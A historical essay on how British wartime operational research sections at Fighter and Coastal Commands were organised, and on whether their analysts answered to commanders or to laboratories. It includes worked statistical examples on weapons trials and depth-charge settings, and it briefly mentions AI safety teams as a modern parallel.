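# Whom analysts should report to: wartime operational research sections and AI safety teams

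## Operational research sections and the rule that they answer to the commander

Operational research is the scientific study of actual operations in order to improve the next ones. The name seems to date from 1938, when a few scientists at Bawdsey, the British Air Ministry's radar research station on the Suffolk coast, studied how well the air defences used radar warnings. According to *The Origins of OR*, a guide from INFORMS, the field's professional society, the term at first meant research on fitting radar into the tactics of the Royal Air Force (RAF). By 1941 it covered any research that helped officers develop tactics or plan combat, whether or not it involved new technology. Much of the work consisted of gathering records and doing basic statistics on them.

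In 1941 the RAF had groups of mostly civilian scientists, called operational research sections, at the headquarters of Fighter, Coastal and Bomber Commands. Each section answered to the officer in charge of the command. Other arrangements were possible, since many of the scientists came from the laboratories that designed the equipment, and two ministries still disagreed in 1943 about where operational research belonged. Whom an analyst reports to affects which records the analyst sees, who hears the result and whether anyone acts on it, so any organisation that pays people to examine its own work faces the same choice. Banks face it with their risk officers, Boeing with its safety engineers, and AI companies with their safety teams, the staff who study, test for or reduce the harm that the companies' models could do.

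### Commands and ministries

The wartime RAF at home was organised into commands, each with its own task. Fighter Command defended Britain against air attack, Bomber Command attacked Germany, and Coastal Command operated over the sea, mainly against submarines. An Air Officer Commanding-in-Chief, or Commander-in-Chief for short, headed each command, and a Senior Air Staff Officer under him ran the operations staff. Groups, stations and squadrons sat below headquarters. A Commander-in-Chief could change how his crews flew, searched and attacked, but he had to ask someone else for a new bomb or a better radar set.

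The Air Ministry was the government department that directed the commands. Before the war it was also responsible for research and equipment, and it had appointed its first Director of Scientific Research in 1924. On 17 May 1940 the government set up a separate Ministry of Aircraft Production, under Lord Beaverbrook, to develop and supply aircraft and their equipment. From then on, the people who directed the fighting and the people who supplied the equipment for it worked for different ministers. The Director of Scientific Research came under the new ministry.

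A technical branch is a laboratory, directorate or ministry that designs, develops or supplies equipment. Its laboratory scientists studied what a radar set could do and how to build a better one. Scientists in an operational research section studied how the same set had performed last month, given the squadrons' actual crews, weather and state of repair, and what those crews might do differently with it. The official history, the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), says the service brought civilians into a fighting headquarters partly because its own technical officers cared more about the equipment itself than about the wider implications of using it.

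### Blackett's memorandum

The best-known statement of what a section was for and whom it should answer to is a paper of a few pages by the physicist Patrick Blackett. He had worked both in a technical establishment and for military commands. According to INFORMS's *Patrick M. S. Blackett*, he designed bombsights at the Royal Aircraft Establishment when war began, and in August 1940 the Army's Anti-Aircraft Command asked him to assemble a group of scientists to improve its guns' aim. In March 1941 he became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command, where he formed the operational research section that June.

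*Scientists at the Operational Level* (Blackett, 1941) is the written version of a talk that Blackett gave to senior staff at the Admiralty, the Navy's ministry, on 16 September. Fighter and Coastal Commands already had operational research sections by then, and Bomber Command formed one that month. So he was recommending to the Navy an arrangement that the RAF already had, in which he himself held the post he described. The Admiralty made him its Chief Adviser on Operational Research from 10 December.

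He began with the data, which lay in operations rooms and included signals, charts of aircraft tracks, combat reports and weather records. Secrecy kept most of it from the technical establishments, so scientists had to analyse it in or near an operations room or not at all. This is a good argument for placing analysts at a headquarters but a weaker one for having them report to its commander, since a laboratory could post its own trusted staff there, as Bawdsey had done at Fighter Command in 1939.

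Scientists were suited to this work because many operational problems depended on probability and the theory of errors, in which they had training and serving officers generally had none. The ablest officers also held executive posts that left no time for detailed analysis. In Blackett's typical study, scientists took the records of, say, six months of air attacks on U-boats and put the results into numbers. They related these to the known performance of the weapons and the other facts of the operations before considering what change of tactics might do better. Blackett thought that collecting the data was enormously important in itself, because operational staffs quite often did not know what they were achieving.

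Blackett's third argument concerned requests for equipment. A command that wanted a new device sent its requirement to a ministry department, which he described as part filter room, part specialist office and part post office. The department then sent it to a technical establishment. Only the command, its groups and its stations knew the real operational facts. Unless staff officers and scientists at the command had worked out the requirement together, it might neither meet the need nor be technically feasible. A section could explain the operational facts to the designers and the technical possibilities to the officers. Blackett added that the section should not become the only channel, because laboratories generally needed direct contact with the units as well.

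The fourth argument was that new devices reached the squadrons almost untested. He wanted everyone to treat the first months of service as an extension of the development trials, with the section linking the operations staff, the department that had produced the device and the unit that had tested it. In a passage on "new weapons for old" he mocked the hope that a gadget would rise like Aphrodite from the Ministry of Aircraft Production, complete with spares and trained crews. He thought too much scientific effort had gone into new devices and too little into using old ones properly, and he wanted many of the best scientists to leave the technical establishments for the commands, at least for a time.

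That last proposal is the most relevant to whom analysts should report to, though Blackett did not draw the connection. A ministry of supply exists to get new equipment built, so a scientist who concludes that crews should keep the old set and learn to use it properly is of little use to the ministry but very useful to a commander.

### The kind of finding that needed a hearing

One small example in the memorandum shows how uncomfortable such a conclusion could be. A technical department has calculated that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B. Over some period of operations A scores two successes and B scores four. Does this prove that B is the better weapon? Blackett pointed to the Poisson distribution, which describes how the count of independent chance events varies from one period to the next. If a weapon averages *m* hits in a given time, the chance of exactly *x* hits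 in that time is

e^(−m) · m^x / x!

He left the sum undone, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose that crews use the two weapons equally often and in similar conditions, and that the department is right, so that B averages *m* successes and A averages 1.5*m*. The chance of two for A and four for B is then

[e^(−1.5m) · (1.5m)² / 2!] × [e^(−m) · m⁴ / 4!]

Nobody knows *m*, but it drops out if we take the total of six successes as given. Each success then has a chance of 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent, of belonging to A, and the chance that A gets two or fewer of the six is

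0.4⁶ + 6(0.6)(0.4⁵) + 15(0.6²)(0.4⁴) ≈ 0.18

So even if the department's figure is right, A will do this badly or worse 18 per cent of the time. If the weapons are equally good, the chance is 34 per cent. The record fits best with B being twice as good as A, but that would make the record only about 2.4 times as probable as the department's figure does. If operations continue in the same proportion until the score is six against twelve, the 18 per cent falls to about 2 per cent, and a commander then has real grounds to doubt the department.

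Six successes are too few to show whether A or B is better. Squadron officers who have seen B work will want to be rid of A, and the department will want to keep A because of its calculation. The scientist has to tell both that the evidence is insufficient, then ask for more operations, planned to make the comparison fair. Blackett noted that controllers and scientists could sometimes arrange operations for this purpose. Only someone at the command can order them, not the superintendent of a laboratory.

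Blackett also estimated the loss from changing over to a new device. He took a weapon's effectiveness at any time as the product of three factors: the number in use, its performance on paper, and a fraction for the state of repair and training. For that fraction he suggested a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−t/T), with *T* somewhere between two months and a year, though he admitted that relatively little was known about its true shape. Suppose a new device is 50 per cent better on paper and *T* is six months, and compare it with an equal number of old devices in good order with trained crews. After two months the new device would deliver 1.5 × (1 − e^(−1/3)), or about 43 per cent, of what the old one would have delivered. It would draw level between the sixth and seventh months, but the command would not make up the accumulated loss until about the seventeenth. The department with the new device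 in production is not the obvious place for analysts to take that estimate.

### Why the head answered to the top

Blackett wrote that a section should be an integral part of its command. Its head should be "directly responsible to the Commander-in-Chief" and might "with advantage" also become his scientific adviser (reprinted in Story, 1968, *A Short History of Operations Research in the United States Navy*). Blackett thought a considerable fraction of the staff should be scientists of the highest standing, because a section that produced only routine statistics would be of very limited use. All of them should spend part of their time at operational stations with the people doing the job.

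He gave no separate argument for the sentence about the Commander-in-Chief, and the rest of the paper does not quite supply one. Secrecy, the knowledge held at commands and the half-tested devices are all reasons to put scientists inside a headquarters, but scientists there could still answer to the Senior Air Staff Officer or to the signals branch. The case for answering to the commander has to rest on the nature of the findings. They concerned several branches at once, some of them showed that a branch was doing its work badly, and the remedy was often an order to all the branches together, which only the commander could give.

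The Air Ministry history prints a June 1943 paper by Harold Larnder, the first head of Fighter Command's section, on the reports of Coastal Command's section. Larnder wrote that the sections were "solely responsible" to the Commander-in-Chief of their command, and could report on request or when they felt they should. In a draft that only the command would see, a scientist could, like a court jester, say things that would give offence coming from anyone else. But before a report went to high authority, the branches it concerned attached their comments, so that the commander read the criticism and the reply together. Larnder expected that if a scientist had consulted those branches properly, they would have little to add except their agreement.

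An older American case suggests what can happen to such work when analysts don't report to the commander. Story, a US Navy lieutenant, describes how Josephus Daniels, the civilian Secretary of the Navy, set up a board of engineers under the inventor Thomas Edison in 1915 and attached it to his own office instead of to the admiral who ran operations. In 1917 Edison went to Washington to study the sinking of Allied ships by submarines. He found no usable collection of data, so he and his assistants made one. They found that only 6 per cent of the sinkings had happened at night, and that ships still followed their pre-war coastal routes. Edison proposed that ships cross the danger zone in darkness, change their routes, and anchor by day in harbours too shallow for a submerged submarine to approach. There is little sign that anyone adopted the plan. Story thinks this was probably because a civilian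 board was advising a civilian, far from the commanders who could have used the result. But he was guessing fifty years later and already held Blackett's view, and the report may simply have been lost between Washington and London. Poor analysis is an unlikely explanation, because operational research sections did this kind of work well in the next war.

Larnder's paper also shows a drawback of this arrangement. No report left the command without a covering letter from its Air Staff, except by special permission. If the letter did not broadly support the findings, Larnder wrote, the section had to consider that it had failed, because it had not convinced its own command. The Air Ministry's Operational Research Centre passed reports between commands, but it had no authority over the sections and circulated only what a command released. A scientist could therefore be as blunt as he liked inside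 the headquarters but had little standing outside it. This works well while the commander is willing to listen, but a commander who made the mistake himself has the most reason to resist the finding, and he also decides who else may read it.

### Four things that "reporting" can mean

The phrase "reported to a commander" combines several facts about a section that can vary separately. The reporting line itself is the chain through which a team gets its tasks, is judged and delivers its findings. For the operational research sections, this line ended at the Commander-in-Chief, who decided the nature and scope of their work.

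The administrative line, through which a team is recruited, paid and promoted, may run to a different organization, as it did in the wartime US Navy. In a letter of August 1945 that Story reprints, Admiral Ernest King, Commander in Chief of the US Fleet, described his Operations Research Group of about seventy civilian scientists. Each had a contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian agency, but was "assigned to and responsible to" King. An advantage of this split is that scientists whose careers depend on a civilian agency have less to fear from annoying an admiral. But a laboratory that keeps control of its people's promotion can also influence what they find worth studying without giving them instructions.

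Direct access is the right to take a finding to the top person without going through intermediate superiors. Larnder at Fighter Command and Basil Dickins at Bomber Command had this right formally through their posts as scientific advisers, and both also headed their sections. A team can have direct access even when a middle-ranking officer sets its daily work. It can also formally report to the top person but seldom get much of that person's time.

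Where analysts sit affects which records and conversations reach them without their asking. Blackett wanted them at headquarters, with regular spells at the stations. The US Navy's Operations Research Group came to think that one place was not enough, and its *ORG Summary Report* (1945) called for part of the group to work in the field and part with the general staff in Washington, with people and ideas moving freely between the two.

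At the start of the war, Fighter Command's scientists worked at its headquarters at Stanmore on problems that the operations staff needed solved, but the radar laboratory that had sent them still administered them and expected information back for its next designs. A later Commander-in-Chief, Sholto Douglas, insisted that they come under his control.

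## Fighter Command: from radar laboratory to commander's staff

The scientists Douglas claimed for his staff had first come to Fighter Command as visitors. From 1936 the Bawdsey laboratory took part in the RAF's yearly air defence exercises, and by the summer of 1938 five radar stations in south-east England could warn of approaching bombers. A. P. Rowe, the laboratory's superintendent, had two small teams studying what happened to those warnings after they left the radar screen.

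E. C. Williams and his team worked on filtering. A radar station could measure an aircraft's distance to within a mile or two, but it measured direction so poorly that the reported position might be wrong by as much as 20 miles. Several stations would therefore report one formation in several places, and a filter room had to combine their reports into a single track. Williams's team found that the best basic method was to ignore the bearings and find where the distances from two stations crossed on the map. They also found that RAF operators with six months' practice read the screens better than the scientists did. Meanwhile, G. A. Roberts and two colleagues watched the controllers at work in the fighter groups' operations rooms. According to the Air Ministry history, Roberts's interest moved from circuits and equipment to the problems of the officer in charge of the whole control system.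 The RAF adopted most of his team's recommendations at once.

Both teams belonged to a technical branch, the Directorate of Communications Development, which the Air Ministry set up in June 1938 to develop radio equipment. The radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt was its director and oversaw Bawdsey. The laboratory was to move to Scotland if war came, but Rowe informally agreed with Squadron Leader R. G. Hart, who ran the radar stations, that a few scientists would stay in the south. In the summer of 1939 Williams's team went to Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore, outside London, for the filter room's first major test in RAF hands. The Commander-in-Chief, Sir Hugh Dowding, found the team so useful that he asked for a permanent section. His Senior Air Staff Officer, Keith Park, pressed Bawdsey to release Roberts's team as well. By the outbreak of war in September both teams were at Stanmore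 under Larnder, a radio engineer from the laboratory.

Fighter Command asked for the scientists and got them, but they still worked for the laboratory. Larnder's title was Liaison Officer to the Directorate of Communications Development, which describes someone who carries information between a laboratory and its customers. From February 1940 his group was called the Stanmore Research Section, but the laboratory still administered it. Only Bawdsey's civilians and two or three RAF officers understood radar at the time, so after a successful interception the Senior Air Staff Officer would send Larnder a note of appreciation, as if he represented the whole radar chain and the research behind it.

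### Work done under the laboratory

The section's daily work soon went beyond liaison. From October 1939 the scientists analysed almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid and kept a continuous watch in the filter room. During one watch, a scientist noticed that the tracks of low-flying German aircraft off the Thames estuary faded at certain points, and suggested to the naval liaison officer in the operations room next door that the aircraft might be laying mines there. The Admiralty acted promptly and got immediate results. The tracks later proved far from infallible as a guide to the mines, but the Navy kept asking for them.

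Some of the section's advice concerned how the command managed its staff. The first filterers were non-commissioned wireless operators, who lacked the authority to deal with station staff and plotters. Early in 1940 the scientists recommended to the command's Chief Signals Officer that filterers should be officers, and after some discussion he agreed. The section also persuaded headquarters to shut down each radar station for an hour a day for maintenance, arguing that the planned gap would do less harm than the random breakdowns it prevented. Roberts was still administered by the laboratory when Fighter Command revised its battle orders in 1940, but he drafted almost all of the commander's orders on the duties of operations room staff.

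The laboratory's side stayed in touch with the work. Each night the filter officer dictated the section's informal report on the day's activity to the radar stations, including criticism of stations that had done badly, and a copy went to the Director of Communications Development. Radar was the main problem for both the command and the designers, so the scientists seldom had to choose between them during these months.

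### The calculation of May 1940

The best-known story about the section is set in May 1940, when the Germans were breaking through in France and the French government wanted more British fighters. In the usual version, Larnder worked overnight on graphs of how quickly Fighter Command would shrink if it sent them. Dowding showed the graphs to the War Cabinet, Winston Churchill relented, and the fighters were kept in Britain, where they helped win the Battle of Britain.

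Part of this is well supported. HyperWar's *Norway to Dunkirk*, a chapter of official history, gives the RAF 57 fighter squadrons that spring, six of them in France. Dowding's minimum for home defence was about 52, so he was already one short. The Air Ministry history confirms that at his request the section made "a few rough calculations" of how soon the command would cease to be an effective force if it kept losing aircraft at the rate of the fighting in France. The mathematics was of the simplest kind. A force of *S* aircraft that loses *L* a day and receives *R* replacements will fall to some lower number *F* after

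(S − F) / (L − R) days.

For example, using invented figures, a force of 600 fighters that lost 25 and replaced 10 each day would fall to 300 in 20 days. The history mentions calculations, not graphs, and adds only that Dowding "presumably used" them to support a judgement he had already made.

The evidence for the scene in the Cabinet room is weaker. In his official despatch, which he wrote in 1941 and The Gazette later printed, Dowding recalled seeing his resources slip away "like sand in an hour-glass" and getting permission to state his case in person. The historian Sebastian Cox compared this account with the Cabinet minutes in his introduction to a reprint of Dowding's *Battle of Britain Despatch* (1946). The minutes show that Sir Cyril Newall, the Chief of the Air Staff and professional head of the RAF, did most of the talking. The next day, with Dowding absent, the Cabinet reversed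 itself and decided to send the equivalent of four more squadrons, with perhaps two to follow. Newall got this stopped by offering a shuttle service of Hurricane squadrons instead. If the graphs did persuade the Cabinet, the effect lasted only one day. They did not form Dowding's own opinion either, because he had been writing to the Air Ministry against further reinforcement of France since July 1939.

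The later literature should also be read with some care. Ray (1992), in *Dowding should go*, a doctoral thesis on the changes of leadership at Fighter Command, pointed out that many writers have relied on two biographies written with Dowding close at hand. Larnder's account of the period, *The Origin of Operational Research* (Larnder, 1984), came out 44 years after the meeting.

Cox also argued that the real question in mid-May was whether more fighters could still hold the front in France, since a German victory there would bring enemy airfields within easy reach of England. Larnder's section had worked out what Fighter Command would lose by sending reinforcements, but not what the squadrons might achieve in France, which Dowding had no reason to ask. Analysts who take their questions from one commander are likely to have the same limitation. The episode is still good evidence about analysts'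 access to commanders, because Dowding took a question of the highest policy to scientists he did not control, and they did the work for him.

### Why the radar chain saturated

In the late summer of 1940, German mass raids sometimes brought more aircraft towards the coast than the radar chain could report, and the section was asked to find out why. An operator read the screen, a teller telephoned the reading to Stanmore, a plotter marked it on the table there, and a filterer combined it with reports from other stations. Aircraft tracks could reach the operations room no faster than the slowest of these people could work. F. L. Sawyer, L. G. H. Huxley and Williams collected tests of how much each person could handle, while scientists on duty in the filter room made observations.

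Their report recommended dividing the filtering among several rooms and adopting a separate procedure for mass raids. It also proposed an operations console for the main stations, where a specially trained officer would control the outgoing information. The officer would mark each aircraft's changing distance on a strip of paper that moved steadily across a duplicate of the radar screen. The shape of the line showed whether the aircraft was approaching or passing across, and it helped the officer keep track of two formations after their echoes had merged. The scientists added that the designers should pay more attention to the comfort of the equipment's users. This was a criticism of their own parent laboratory, among others, and there is no sign that anyone tried to suppress it.

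The first console was ready for trial later that year at Dunkirk, a radar station in Kent. The section worked with No. 60 Group, the RAF formation that ran the stations, to write instructions for every crew member. It also held conferences for users and designers, and plotters and radar operators later exchanged jobs for a time to learn each other's difficulties. The report remained useful for years and circulated in NATO countries after the war as a guide to what a fully manned reporting system should achieve.

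Dividing the filter room took longer. Separate rooms already served, or were about to serve, the far north and the west of England, where the chain was expanding, but Stanmore still handled everything from Aberdeen to the Isle of Wight. Half a dozen stations might detect aircraft across any new boundary, and all the telephone lines would need rearranging. The Air Ministry history credits the section with persuading the command that the division was desirable and helping to show that it could work. In a despatch published in The London Gazette (1948), Douglas wrote that dividing the Stanmore room became possible at the end of 1940 and was complete in September 1941. He said another motive was the RAF's decision to give the groups control of air raid warnings.

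Dowding himself may have been an obstacle. A contributor to an online discussion, *If the RAF had been defeated in the Battle of Britain*, quotes him asking to be "spared the necessity of discussing the question afresh", and reports that he thought separate filter rooms would waste money and save very little time. A forum post is weak evidence, but the dates fit, because Douglas replaced Dowding in November 1940 and the division of the Stanmore room began soon afterwards. If the post is right, three scientists at Dowding's headquarters recommended a change that he was resisting, while their laboratory, not Dowding, administered them. It is impossible to know whether they would have written the same report as members of his staff.

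### Douglas's precedent

By the end of 1940 the old arrangement was breaking up for reasons that had little to do with Fighter Command. Bawdsey's laboratory had become the Telecommunications Research Establishment, under the new Ministry of Aircraft Production. Larnder's section did not go with it, and formally became responsible to Watson-Watt, who was now Scientific Adviser on telecommunications at the Air Ministry. But the section had become indispensable to the command's air staff, and much of its work now concerned problems specific to Fighter Command. Douglas insisted on directing that work, which left the Air Ministry with only nominal control. In about June 1941 the section became Operational Research Section Fighter Command, and Larnder also became scientific adviser. The new sections at Coastal and Bomber Commands followed the precedent that year.

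The filtering experiments, the commissioning of filterers, the May calculation and the capacity report all came before the rule, which makes it hard to credit the rule with the section's success. The scientists already had desks at headquarters, a commander who brought them problems, and staff officers who acted on the answers. Their tie to the laboratory also helped when a problem required new radar equipment. In August 1940 Larnder explained why the existing stations could not guide a night fighter close enough to a bomber, and suggested how to modify one type so that it could. The radar laboratory and the Royal Aircraft Establishment developed the equipment, and six of the new stations were working by the end of the year.

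Douglas's change probably made more difference to what the section studied. By 1942 its members were analysing films of air combat to see how accurately pilots judged range and aim. They also began to study how squadrons used their ground crews. In July 1943 a party went to a squadron of Mosquito night fighters at Hunsdon and recorded what every maintenance man was doing in each quarter-hour. The superintendent of a radar laboratory would probably not have funded that study, but a commander short of men had good reason to want it. However, the section had started to branch out before Douglas intervened, and as it grew it would have had more people for such questions anyway.

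A commander could also act quickly on a proposal that suited him. By 1942 Fighter Command was flying sweeps over northern France, and the section found the information from the filter rooms too slow and too inaccurate to direct fighters there. It proposed a special radar station whose controller would direct the formations himself. In May 1942 Douglas ordered immediate improvements, and the experimental station received the highest priority. By June it was working at Appledore in Kent. The laboratory still had to help build it. Appledore does not prove that the new reporting line was faster, because the console of 1940 had also gone from recommendation to trial within months under the earlier arrangement.

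### The move to Garston

The closest thing to an experiment came in 1943, when the section moved briefly from Stanmore to Garston, near Watford. It still answered to the Commander-in-Chief, as far as the Air Ministry history records, but it lost daily contact with the operations and intelligence branches. Its work "soon fell below standard", and it later returned to the headquarters, by then named Air Defence of Great Britain.

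Comparison with the section's first year suggests that distance from headquarters hurt its work. The scientists did some of their best work in 1940, when they sat at headquarters under a laboratory's administration, and did worse in 1943, when they answered to the commander but worked a few miles away. The remark about minelaying shows how this could happen. Nobody at the Admiralty had asked for an analysis of fading tracks, and the scientist who noticed them had only to speak to the officer in the next room. From Garston, reporting them would have taken a telephone call or a memorandum, and someone would first have had to be looking at the plots.

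However, the comparison is weak evidence. The history gives no measure of the standard, no examples of poor work and no length of stay. In the same year Larnder left to head Coastal Command's section, and A. F. Wilkins, another Bawdsey man, succeeded him. Experienced members were also leaving to start sections elsewhere, so some decline was likely wherever the rest were based. The history draws mainly on accounts that the sections prepared after the war, so the verdict on Garston may have come from people who had resented the move. The INFORMS guide to the literature lists no other history of operational research at Fighter Command to check it against.

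Even if the history is right about the cause, the Garston case shows only that answering to the commander did not make up for working away from his staff. The reporting line stayed the same throughout, so the move can't show how much that line mattered. According to the same history, Coastal Command's section had closer links with its operational branches than Fighter Command's had, although both sections answered to a Commander-in-Chief.

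### Routine statistics

Because the section was useful to headquarters, it also took on a great deal of routine work. When the German night raids intensified in late 1940, it began a nightly analysis of the defence. It counted fighters sent up, attempted interceptions, radar contacts, sightings and combats, and sorted them by type of enemy activity and by moonlight. The figures went to the Air Secretary's scientific committee and to the Prime Minister's committee on night air defence. At the end of 1941 the section produced a similar summary for intruders, the fighters that looked for German aircraft over German bases at night. From the following spring it did this every month.

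Some of this counting led to useful findings. By the spring of 1943 the section had established from the figures that intruders without radar could not destroy enemy aircraft when few were flying, and that the command should give them other duties at such times. But most of the work was compilation, which needed many people. By 1943 the section had 63 scientific staff, only five of them principal or senior scientific officers. The Air Ministry history concludes that statistical work inflated the section, diluted its scientific staff and made it lose some of its best qualities as a research group, a danger Blackett's memorandum had warned of.

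The section had earlier succeeded in handing work over to others. Women's Auxiliary Air Force officers took over the watch in the filter room, and the RAF took over plotting minelayers. Statistics were harder to hand over, and the headquarters records branch did not take on the intruder summary until the last few months of the war. Other commands handled the problem better. Coastal Command had separate statistical sections, and at Bomber Command a small subsection of the scientists' group did the counting on punched-card machines.

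The designers also put pressure on the sections. The Air Ministry history mentions a tendency for operational research sections to become a "sales agency" for the Telecommunications Research Establishment's devices, and says that they resisted it. Fighter Command's section, for example, sharply criticised the equipment that identified friendly aircraft by radar, and sent the Chief Signals Officer a list of the equipment's likely weaknesses, which proved accurate. The section was less successful at protecting its research time from the air staff's demand for figures.

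## Coastal Command: what the commander could change and what he could not

Coastal Command's section avoided the growth that had weakened Fighter Command's. It never had more than about 25 members, and *Background*, Lancaster University's short account of the section, gives the average as sixteen. As at Stanmore, the connection with scientists began with radar. In the autumn of 1940 the radar laboratory lent J. C. Kendrew to the command, mainly to teach squadrons to use their airborne sets and to carry information between the command, the laboratory and the Ministry of Aircraft Production. The Air Ministry history does not count this as operational research. Before Blackett formed the section in June 1941, Larnder came over from Fighter Command to advise on its make-up.

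Sir Philip Joubert, who took over the command that June, could give orders to his squadrons and his staff. But the Admiralty had operational control of Coastal Command from 1941, the Air Ministry supplied its aircraft, and the Ministry of Aircraft Production developed many of its weapons. Joubert could therefore approve some of the section's recommendations on his own, but others also needed the agreement of two or three ministries.

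### Williams's study of depth charges

The physicist E. J. Williams, who later succeeded Blackett as head of the section, began by asking why aircraft sank so few U-boats. The aircraft's main weapon was the depth charge, a canister of explosive set off by water pressure at a chosen depth, and they dropped several in a line, called a stick. According to the historian Colin Baxter, Williams examined 215 attacks and found that only two, about 1 per cent, had definitely sunk a U-boat. Another 2.5 per cent had probably done so, and 15 per cent had caused some damage.

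Crews set their charges to explode 100 to 150 feet down. The naval analyst Brian McCue, reviewing Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*, explains that aircraft arrived overhead on average about 50 seconds after a U-boat disappeared, and that it could dive that deep in the meantime. But in those 50 seconds it could also travel some distance in an unknown direction, so the crew had little idea where to aim.

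Williams found that in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than fifteen seconds. Crews knew where these U-boats were, but the charges sank well below them before exploding. Tests suggested that the 250-pound charge had a lethal radius of only 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded at a depth of 100 feet could not sink a U-boat less than 80 feet down.

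He estimated that a U-boat in this group was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer. If so, the group accounted for

(0.4 × 10) / (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 87 per cent

of the sinkings that the command might have achieved. Crews had been setting their charges for the other 13 per cent. Williams recommended a setting of 25 feet and closer spacing within the stick, and expected 10 to 20 per cent of attacks to succeed.

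A paper of December 1939, apparently by analysts attached to an armament group, had already made the central point that many U-boats were on or near the surface when attacked, and Coastal Command's air staff knew how much these targets mattered. But the command didn't get its first 700 depth charges until August 1940, so in 1939 it had hardly any to reset. The earlier analysts' failure therefore doesn't show that they worked for the wrong organisation.

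The section also wanted a stronger explosive, to increase the lethal radius. If a U-boat's position is uncertain in all three dimensions, the chance of catching it is proportional to the volume of the lethal sphere, and so to the cube of the radius. A radius 20 per cent larger would multiply the chance by

1.2³ = 1.728

which the Air Ministry history rounds to a gain of some 75 per cent. The gain would be smaller against a U-boat on the surface. Its depth is known, so if the charge explodes at that depth only the horizontal error matters, and the chance rises by 1.2², or 44 per cent.

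A larger radius was also hard to get. According to Lancaster University's *Choosing the Depth*, the section found that the force of an explosion fell off roughly with the square of the distance, so the lethal radius grew only with the square root of the explosive's power. Officials variously put the advantage of Torpex, the new explosive the section wanted, at 35 or 50 per cent. That would increase the radius by 16 to 22 per cent and, by the cube rule, the chance of a kill by 57 to 84 per cent. That gain was well worth having, but Williams expected a tenfold improvement from changing the depth and spacing.

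### Changes within the command

Changing the aircraft's camouflage required only paint and the command's consent. The section analysed sightings up to May 1941 and found that nearly 40 per cent of the U-boats were already diving when the crew first saw them. Another 20 per cent showed only a periscope. At least 60 per cent had therefore seen the aircraft first, and an unknown number had dived unseen. Many of the aircraft were bombers with undersides painted black for night raids. Over the Atlantic, U-boat look-outs usually saw them against bright cloud, while their undersides received only light reflected from the sea, about a twentieth as strong as the light from the sky. Even a perfectly white aircraft would look dark against the cloud, but a black one was far easier to see.

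In the spring of 1941 No. 15 Group, one of the command's own formations, asked to replace the aircraft's black paint with light blue. The section encouraged these experiments, and by the end of the year the aircraft had white undersides. HistoryNet's popular version wrongly says that Blackett worked this out himself and that the command promptly repainted its aircraft. Lancaster University's *Analysis of Decisions* describes a 1944 check that found the share of U-boats escaping detection had fallen from about two-thirds to between 10 and 35 per cent, depending on visibility. Better look-out by the aircrews also helped, and German crews may have been less well trained by then.

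The section disagreed about radar with the laboratory that had lent Kendrew. In the laboratory's theory, the range at which radar picked up a U-boat grew with the square root of the aircraft's height. Early trials seemed to confirm this, so the air staff favoured flying high. Some squadrons disagreed, because echoes from the waves also spread further across the screen as the aircraft climbed. The section compared the operational records and found that above 500 to 1,000 feet the detection range grew much more slowly than the theory predicted, while the spread of the wave echoes did grow roughly with the square root of height. The best height was the one at which the detection range most exceeded the spread of the wave echoes. With the radar then in use, flying above 2,000 feet brought little or no gain.

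The laboratory and the command's Signals Branch disputed this until the autumn of 1942, when German countermeasures against that radar changed the problem. The command chose the height for later sets from operational results. Because the scientists answered to Joubert, they could keep disagreeing with the laboratory without contradicting their employer. But he evidently did not settle the argument for them, even though the Signals Branch was part of his own headquarters.

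The command had more success with maintenance. It was short of aircraft and asked the section how to reduce the time its aircraft spent under repair. Williams started the work in 1942, and the biologist Cecil Gordon supervised it. They concluded that a squadron could not maximize both its flying and the number of aircraft it kept ready to fly. A ready aircraft left on the ground in good weather improves the readiness figures, but it flies no patrols and gives the mechanics nothing to do.

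Gordon's team tested this on a squadron of Whitley bombers. They drew up its flying plan and added one sortie per day of suitable weather until there was always an aircraft waiting for mechanics. An observer then noted the state of each aircraft every half-hour, and the team recorded the men's work to see whether any one trade was holding up the rest. In three of the five months of the trial, the squadron beat its own previous record for flying per aircraft by 61 per cent. It beat the best average of any squadron by 79 per cent, with little change to the maintenance organisation beyond keeping it fully occupied.

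A plan like this set when the operations staff would fly and how the engineers would arrange their work. The scientists could not give orders to either group, and neither group could give orders to the other, but the Commander-in-Chief could direct both. He had the scientists help design the system for the whole command. When a later section made similar studies at Transport Command, technical officers were grateful, but some senior officers feared that an advisory body was overreaching.

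### Changes that needed a ministry

The depth setting took much longer to change. According to Baxter, the Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Warfare Committee accepted Williams's report in the summer of 1941 and reduced the setting to 50 feet as a first step. The Lancaster University account says this change was made by the end of that year, but that errors in the fuses made the true depth about 65 feet. According to the Air Ministry history, however, no charge could explode at less than 100 feet until a new firing device appeared in July 1942. In all three accounts, the 25-foot setting came only in the summer of 1942, about a year after Williams's study. Blackett later wrote that they had "only turned a depth-setting adjuster", which leaves out the work of developing a device that would fire reliably so near the surface.

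Getting Torpex took a long correspondence, which Baxter follows through the archives. In September 1941 Joubert asked the Air Ministry for RDX, the scarce explosive that was Torpex's main ingredient. The ministry offered a weaker explosive because it wanted the RDX for bombs. Patrick Huskinson, the director of armament development at the Ministry of Aircraft Production, doubted the figures for Torpex and suggested that the Admiralty should give up some of its own supply. Joubert sent Huskinson's reply to Blackett, who was by then at the Admiralty. Blackett suspected that Huskinson had played down Torpex, "possibly unconsciously", to protect the supply for RAF bombs.

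Joubert's headquarters then invited the officials to see the problem for themselves. At the meeting on 13 February, Huskinson promised to stress the problem's importance to both ministries. Three days later he wrote that it was "entirely a supply question" and that someone else should press the Admiralty. The first Torpex charges arrived in April, about seven months after Joubert's request. By June the command was receiving 600 a month. George Creasy, the Admiralty's director of anti-submarine warfare, then won a larger share of the RDX, enough for 3,000.

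The commander agreed with his scientists, understood their argument and pressed it repeatedly. Although he had no RDX to allocate, reporting to him gave them a high-ranking advocate, who was probably more effective than a scientist writing to the ministries himself. It also helped that the section's former head now worked at the Admiralty and could give Joubert a candid opinion of what the ministries were telling him.

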